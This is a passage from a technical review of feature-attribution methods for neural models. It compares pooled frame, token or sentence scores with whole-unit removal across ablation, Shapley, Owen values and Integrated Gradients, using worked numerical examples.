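DocXEval includes an agreement analysis, but it compares measures of explanation quality, not the explanations themselves. Another of its analyses comes closer to testing whether methods agree, by counting how many of the top 10% of units in each document belong to each type of input. On a dataset of scanned pages in 16 classes, raw attention's top units were mostly in the image, with a share of up to 80%. Occlusion, which blanks out small windows of the input, also favoured the image, but Integrated Gradients favoured the text. On receipts and forms, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both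 gave the image little weight.

Chance explains some of the gap between raw attention and the other two methods, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Consider a page with 200 words and a 224 × 224 pixel image, which has 196 patches. Random scores would give the image about 50% of the top units under raw attention, which scores only text and image, but about 25% under the other two methods, which also score word order and page position separately. But occlusion and Integrated Gradients use the same units, and they still disagreed on the scanned pages about whether the model relied more on words or pictures. Methods can therefore disagree even when the input is grouped about as coarsely as possible.

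### Prompts: averaging over sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces how a prompt influences each sentence that a language model writes, both directly and through earlier sentences of the answer. For methods that score tokens, it builds a table of every earlier token's influence on every generated token, then averages the scores for each pair of sentences. For example, the average for a generated sentence of 10 tokens and a prompt sentence of 20 tokens covers 200 scores. For the graph, it sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

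Averaging affects these shares as well as the ranking. Suppose a 20-token prompt sentence has a total influence of 0.6 and a 5-token sentence has 0.3. The long sentence gets two thirds of the credit if scores are summed but only one third if they are averaged (0.03 against 0.06), and the graph passes this share on to every later sentence that depends on it. The perturbation methods in the study replace whole sentences and measure the total effect, without dividing by length. The paper tests faithfulness and the coverage of relevant sentences, but does not compare sentence scores with token scores, so it doesn't show whether averaging helps.

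Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) compared two unit sizes in *Tokengeist*. Their program traces a claim in an AI assistant's answer back to the messages or tool results it came from. It scores every earlier sentence, gives each conversation turn its highest sentence score, and repeats the process from the top-scoring turns. The team also ran it with single words as units, on 122 claims from 20 conversations.

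| Attribution method | Conversations | Better unit | Gain in link accuracy (F1) | Gain in sources found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | ConFETTI | Sentence | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| AT2 | ConFETTI | Sentence | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AttnTrace | TauBench | Word | 0.07 | 0.28 |

AT2 weights the model's attention heads by a learned rule. AttnTrace runs the model repeatedly on random parts of the context. On TauBench, using sentences as units also improved link accuracy by 0.13 for average attention, but results for AT2 were mixed.

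Tang and colleagues attribute the advantage of sentences to attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and common words, which they say a sentence score averages out. For average attention, however, their formula sums the weights within a sentence without correcting for length. A large weight on a comma is therefore not reduced, but other sentences can have larger totals. If one turn has 20 tokens with a weight of 0.01 each and another has a comma with 0.06 and three words with 0.005 each, the second turn ranks higher with word units (0.06 against 0.01), but the first ranks higher with sentence units (0.20 against 0.075), partly because it is longer. Dividing by length would show how much of the improvement comes from long sentences.

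The team suggests that smaller units give AttnTrace's random sampling finer control over what it includes. But word units make AttnTrace far slower, so the team kept sentences as the unit for all three methods. With so few conversations, the difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

These gains show a closer match with reference graphs that language models produced and people partly checked. Tang and colleagues point out that such graphs do not represent the model's internal causes, so the comparison does not measure agreement between explanations or, strictly, faithfulness.

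They also ran AttnTrace three times with sentence units, and its average scores hardly changed. Across runs, the share of sources found for 493 ConFETTI claims had a standard deviation of at most 1.1 percentage points. This doesn't imply high rerun agreement, because the results for individual claims could vary independently by about 24 points and still give that standard deviation for the average. Comparing which turns each run selected for the same claim would measure rerun agreement directly, and repeating the comparison with word units would show whether sentences improve it.

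## Why a pooled score differs from the effect of removing the whole unit

In the speech and long-text studies, pooled scores and whole-unit scores agreed to different degrees, although the models, units and measure stayed the same. Sampling error explains part of this. But the two kinds of score can differ even without noise, because models respond to combinations of frames or tokens and not to each one separately. How much they differ depends on the attribution method.

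### Ablation: twenty small removals or one large one

Suppose "kitchen" has 20 frames and the model recognises the word as long as any one of them remains. Silencing a single frame changes nothing, so every frame scores 0. The pooled score is also 0, whether we take the sum, mean or maximum. Silencing the whole word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the whole-unit score is 1.

If the model needs all 20 frames, silencing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the frame scores add up to 20. Silencing the whole word also lowers the output by only 1, so the mean of the frame scores equals the word's effect and the sum is too large. If each frame instead adds 1/20 to the output, the sum is right and the mean, 0.05, is too small. No single pooling rule recovers the word's effect in all three cases.

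Shen and colleagues suspect that speech is closer to the first case, because neighbouring frames carry much the same information. A less extreme version of that case shows why averaging doesn't help. Suppose the output is 1 − 0.5ᵏ when k of the word's 20 frames survive. Removing one frame lowers the output by about 0.000001, while removing all 20 lowers it by almost 1. If retraining shifts each frame score by an independent random amount of about 0.001, averaging over the word reduces the shift to about 0.0002, which is still more than 200 times the effect of removing one frame.

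LIME can fail in the same way, even though it switches off many frames at once. If each frame has a 50% chance of being off, all 20 frames of "kitchen" are off together in about one altered recording in a million. A sample of a few thousand will almost certainly have at least part of the word in every recording. If the units are words instead of frames, about half of the recordings leave out "kitchen" entirely.

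Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proposed a test of this gap, called Sensitivity-n, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The test removes a set of n features and compares the change in output with the sum of their scores. They proved that ablation, Integrated Gradients and three related methods pass for every n only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, they measured the correlation between the two quantities over 100 random sets per input and averaged it over a thousand inputs. For single-feature ablation, the correlation fell as the sets grew. On a shallow classifier of film reviews, it stayed near its maximum for almost all set sizes because each word contributed to the output roughly independently.

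In one example, they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of importance, as ranked by each method, and recorded the fall in output. The output fell faster at first with the ablation ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had fallen further with the Integrated Gradients ranking. Their explanation is that many pixels in the middle of the image matter together, although none of them matters much alone.

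The parts of a word or object lie side by side and are probably more redundant than pixels chosen at random. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a variant that removes random sets of image segments instead of pixels, which is closer to comparing a pooled score with the effect of removing the whole unit.

### How often each method counts an interaction

All these cases fit one formula, in which a model's output is a sum of terms Δ(S), one for each set S of units. Δ(S) is the output when only the units in S are present, minus the terms for all smaller sets within S. If S has more than one member, the term is an interaction. Suppose a word has two frames, and the output is 1 whether one or both are present. Each frame contributes 1 alone, so the interaction between them is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

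Suppose a set S has s units, k of them in the word being scored, and touches g words in total. The word's score then includes Δ(S) with the following weight:

| Method | Pooled score (sum) | Whole-unit score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | k | 1 |
| Shapley values | k/s | 1/g |

The weights for single units come from Herbinger and colleagues, and summing them over the word gives the pooled column. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) confirms that ablating a group captures every effect that involves at least one of its members. In the two-frame word, pooled ablation counts the interaction twice (1 + 1 − 2 = 0), while removing the whole word counts it once (1 + 1 − 1 = 1).

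Interactions inside a word therefore distort pooled ablation scores but not pooled Shapley values, because k/s and 1/g are both 1 when S lies within the word. The distortion also affects how well methods agree. The next table adds a third method, which starts from silence, adds one frame at a time and records the rise in output. The word still has 20 frames, and no other word affects the output.

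| How the model uses the frames | Remove one frame at a time, sum | Add one frame at a time, sum | Shapley values, sum | Whole word, all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame adds 1/20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one frame is enough | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs all 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When whole words are the units, the three methods' scores can differ only because of interactions between words, whereas pooled scores can also differ because of interactions within a word. Whole-word scores should therefore agree better than pooled scores across these methods if most interactions are within words, but not if most are between words.

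Herbinger and colleagues reduce this disagreement without changing the units. They split a dataset into groups of cases in which features interact little, such as working days and days off in bicycle rental records. With up to eight groups, the disagreement between removing features and adding them to an empty input fell to 4% of its original level on test data for one model. Some fall was inevitable because their algorithm chooses the groups to minimise this disagreement, but the size of the fall suggests that a few interactions caused most of the disagreement.

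### Shapley values: the same model, but different shares

Shapley values add up to the model's output minus a base value, whether the units are tokens or sentences. Zafar and colleagues use this property to justify summing token scores within a sentence. But the property fixes only the total for the whole text, not each sentence's share.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects the word "lights" and at least one of the n frames of "kitchen", and 0 otherwise. If the units are the two words, they can be added in two orders, and adding the second word always raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word therefore averages a contribution of 1/2 over the two orders.

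Now split "kitchen" into its n frames and keep "lights" as one unit. A frame of "kitchen" gets credit only if it arrives after "lights" and before every other frame of "kitchen". This happens in some frame's favour exactly when "lights" arrives first. Since "lights" is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, the pooled share of "kitchen" is

1/(n + 1)

For 20 frames, "kitchen" gets 0.048 and "lights" gets the remaining 0.952. This makes "lights" 20 times as important as "kitchen", while the other division makes them equally important, even though the model is the same and both divisions add up to 1.

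Splitting both words into frames doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on their lengths. Let "kitchen" have 20 frames and "lights" 5, and compare two models that each need both words:

| Model | "kitchen", pooled | "lights", pooled | Each word as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one frame of each word is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The model needs every frame of both words | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

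In the first model, the credit goes to the word whose first frame arrives later, which favours the shorter word. In the second, it goes to the word that contains the last frame, which favours the longer one. Averaging over frames still leaves the scores unequal in the first model (0.01 for "kitchen" and 0.16 for "lights") but produces a tie in the second.

The two models give the same output for every recording in which each word is either complete or absent. If two training runs produced them, their whole-unit scores would agree exactly, but their pooled scores would rank the words in opposite orders. More sampling would not change this, because the scores contain no sampling error.

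Research on grouped features, mostly in tabular data, has also compared pooled scores with whole-group scores. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that summed and whole-group Shapley values are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The second condition matters because they fill in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. If absent features are always replaced with silence, the first condition is enough.

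These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An interaction between one feature in each of two groups is split evenly between the groups either way, since k/s and 1/g are both 1/2. In a simulation with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that such interactions did not widen the gap for a linear model, but that correlation between features did. The gap was large for their non-linear model even when features were independent, although its interactions also involved only two features each. The formula gives no gap in that case, so error in the paper's random estimates may explain the result.

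Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed version, which takes longer to compute and isn't in general a Shapley value for the groups. In a car insurance example, they put 23 features into three groups, which reduces the number of subsets from about 8.4 million to 8. They don't report the summed scores for that example, so it doesn't show how much summed scores and group scores differ in practice.

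One advantage of summing frame scores is that a word's total stays the same however one groups the other words, whereas its whole-unit Shapley value depends on that grouping. For example, if a model needs three words, each gets a whole-unit value of 1/3, but merging the second and third into one phrase raises the first word's value to 1/2.

#### Frame scores that add up to the word's score

Owen values, a variant of Shapley values from game theory, keep both levels of detail. They use only orders in which all the frames of a word arrive consecutively. In the first example, "lights" comes before "kitchen" in half of these orders, and whichever frame of "kitchen" arrives first gets the credit. Each of the 20 frames of "kitchen" scores 0.025, and they add up to 0.5, the same as the whole-unit score.

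Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) study values of this kind alongside plain sums and whole-group scores in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. For five words of 20 frames each, exact Owen values for one word require on the order of 2²⁵ subsets (about 34 million), compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for ordinary Shapley values. Running a neural network on 34 million subsets is still a lot of computation, so sampling would be necessary in practice.

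Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that, if the groups are independent, models that make similar predictions on real data get similar whole-group scores, even when the models rely on different features within a group.

For sums, they show that the two main ways of filling in absent features give the same result only if the model's output is also a sum of separate terms, one for each group. The "kitchen" and "lights" example breaks that assumption because the model needs both words. These results favour whole-unit scores but apply only loosely to speech, because words in a command depend on one another and silence isn't a typical value from the data.

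### Integrated Gradients: nothing lost in the sum

Integrated Gradients has no such gap. Imagine that each word has a volume control that fades all its frames from silence to full strength, and that all the controls move up together. This is the straight path that the method already uses. A word's score is the part of the rise in output that comes from its own control. For a word G, the chain rule gives

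score(G) = ∫₀¹ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂f/∂xᵢ] dα = Σ IGᵢ

where both sums run over the inputs i in G and the gradient is taken along the path. Computing Integrated Gradients for whole words therefore gives exactly the sum of the frame scores. The same is true of the approximation that a program computes, as long as it uses the same steps for both.

Shen and colleagues divided each word's sum by its number of frames, which is the same for all nine copies of the model, so adding up the frames can't have caused the low word-level agreement they found for Integrated Gradients. The copies also shared a baseline and path, so the disagreement must come from their gradients along that path. Taking absolute values or the maximum would break this equality.

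However, an exact sum for a word still doesn't equal the effect of removing it. Let b be the volume of "lights" and a₁ to aₙ the volumes of the n frames of "kitchen", all between 0 and 1, and let the output be

f = b × [1 − (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₙ)]

This is a smooth version of the model that needs "lights" and any one frame of "kitchen". Along the straight path, the frames of "kitchen" receive a total of

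∫₀¹ n × α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ dα = 1/(n + 1)

or 0.048 for 20 frames, exactly as with Shapley values for separate frames. The reason is that the part in brackets levels off early. At 10% volume it has already reached 0.88, but "lights" is still at 0.10, so the output has hardly risen. Most of the later rise goes to "lights". Removing "kitchen" from the full recording would cost 1.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses this levelling off, called saturation, as a general problem for path methods. The scores also depend on the path: "kitchen" gets 1 if it fades in after "lights", and 0 if it fades in before. On each path, the frame scores add up exactly to the word's score. Changing the word-level result therefore requires a different path or baseline, because pooling the frame scores differently won't recover the effect of removing the word.

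Plain gradients also sum exactly, but their sum is only the slope of the output when all the word's input values rise by the same amount.

### Noise or different cues?

Low agreement between seeds can come from noisy measurement or from models that use different cues. Pooling can reduce the noise, but it removes a real difference between models only if their cues lie within the same unit.

For methods that sample at random, the noise is easy to define. For ablation, two models' scores for unit i differ by

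[f₁(x) − f₂(x)] − [f₁(x without i) − f₂(x without i)]

If both models are equally confident about the original recording, the whole difference in their scores comes from how they respond to the altered one. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves a general bound of this kind, in which the distance between two models depends on how the method removes features. Ablation therefore has no measurement noise in the strict sense. But a tiny difference in how two copies react to 20 milliseconds of silence may have little to do with which words they use, so it acts as noise for someone who wants to know about words.

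For a sampling method, rerun agreement can be used to correct seed agreement for noise. Each model needs its own random draws so that the noise is independent between runs. If the noise is also equally large for both models, dividing the seed correlation by the rerun correlation estimates what the seed correlation would be without noise. A seed correlation of 0.30 with a rerun correlation of 0.40 gives 0.75, so the models probably use similar cues and the method measures them noisily. With a rerun correlation of 0.95, the same seed correlation gives only 0.32, so noise would explain little of the disagreement.

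Increasing the number of draws is a second check. If seed agreement keeps rising towards 1, sampling error was the main problem. If it levels off at, say, 0.5 while rerun agreement approaches 1, the remaining gap comes from the models or from their responses to altered inputs.

Ablation and Integrated Gradients give the same scores on every rerun, so they need a different test. Ranjan and colleagues' stability test, which alters the recording slightly, would work. If these alterations change one model's explanations as much as explanations differ between training runs, small details of the input could account for the disagreement between runs.

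The most direct test of different cues is to exchange the explanations. Suppose one copy's explanation ranks "kitchen" first and another's ranks "cooker" first. Silence each word in turn for both copies:

| Word silenced | Fall in output, copy 1 | Fall in output, copy 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" | 0.8 | 0.1 | Different cues |
| "cooker" | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| "kitchen" | 0.5 | 0.5 | Similar cues, noisy explanations |
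| "cooker" | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The numbers are invented. If neither removal has much effect on either copy, the words may be substitutes for each other, and the test should also silence both words at once. None of the speech or text studies reports such an exchange. It would be especially useful for speaker and gender recognition, where different cues could plausibly explain the low agreement.

### What whole-unit removal costs

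Removing a whole word creates an input that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. People don't normally fall silent for 400 milliseconds in the middle of a command, so the output may fall because the gap is unusual rather than because the word is missing. Retrained copies of the model may also respond differently to the gap.

Removing small units can be less natural than removing large ones. In the comparison of Wikipedia passages, deleting random words disturbed BERT more than deleting full sentences. But removing larger units can change what an explanation highlights. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

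Filling the gap with something plausible would make the input more natural. However, Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating the absent part from everything else, which is hard for inputs with many features. If the filler restores the missing word from its context, the output may not fall at all. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also gives a weaker guarantee for this approach than for a fixed baseline, with a higher upper limit on how much scores can change after a small change to the input.

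Whole-unit removal also requires unit boundaries in advance, and small errors in them can change the score. If any one frame of "kitchen" is enough to preserve the model's output, a boundary that is off by 20 milliseconds leaves one frame in place and the score drops from 1 to 0. After correcting the boundary, one can pool existing frame scores again without rerunning the model, but whole-unit scores require new runs.

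Many inputs have no correct boundaries between units. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no standard way to group features, and suggest that explaining a prediction with several groupings may help. Miroshnikov and colleagues group features that depend strongly on one another, which keeps redundant features together. This works for a table whose columns keep their meaning from row to row, but it is harder for recordings, where the same word can occur at any time.

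Removing one unit at a time also misses redundancy between units, such as "kitchen" and "cooker" in the same command. Removing pairs would detect this, and would take 10 extra runs for a five-word command but 6,786 for an article of 117 sentences. Even removing pairs would miss a cue such as the pitch of a voice, because every remaining word still carries it.
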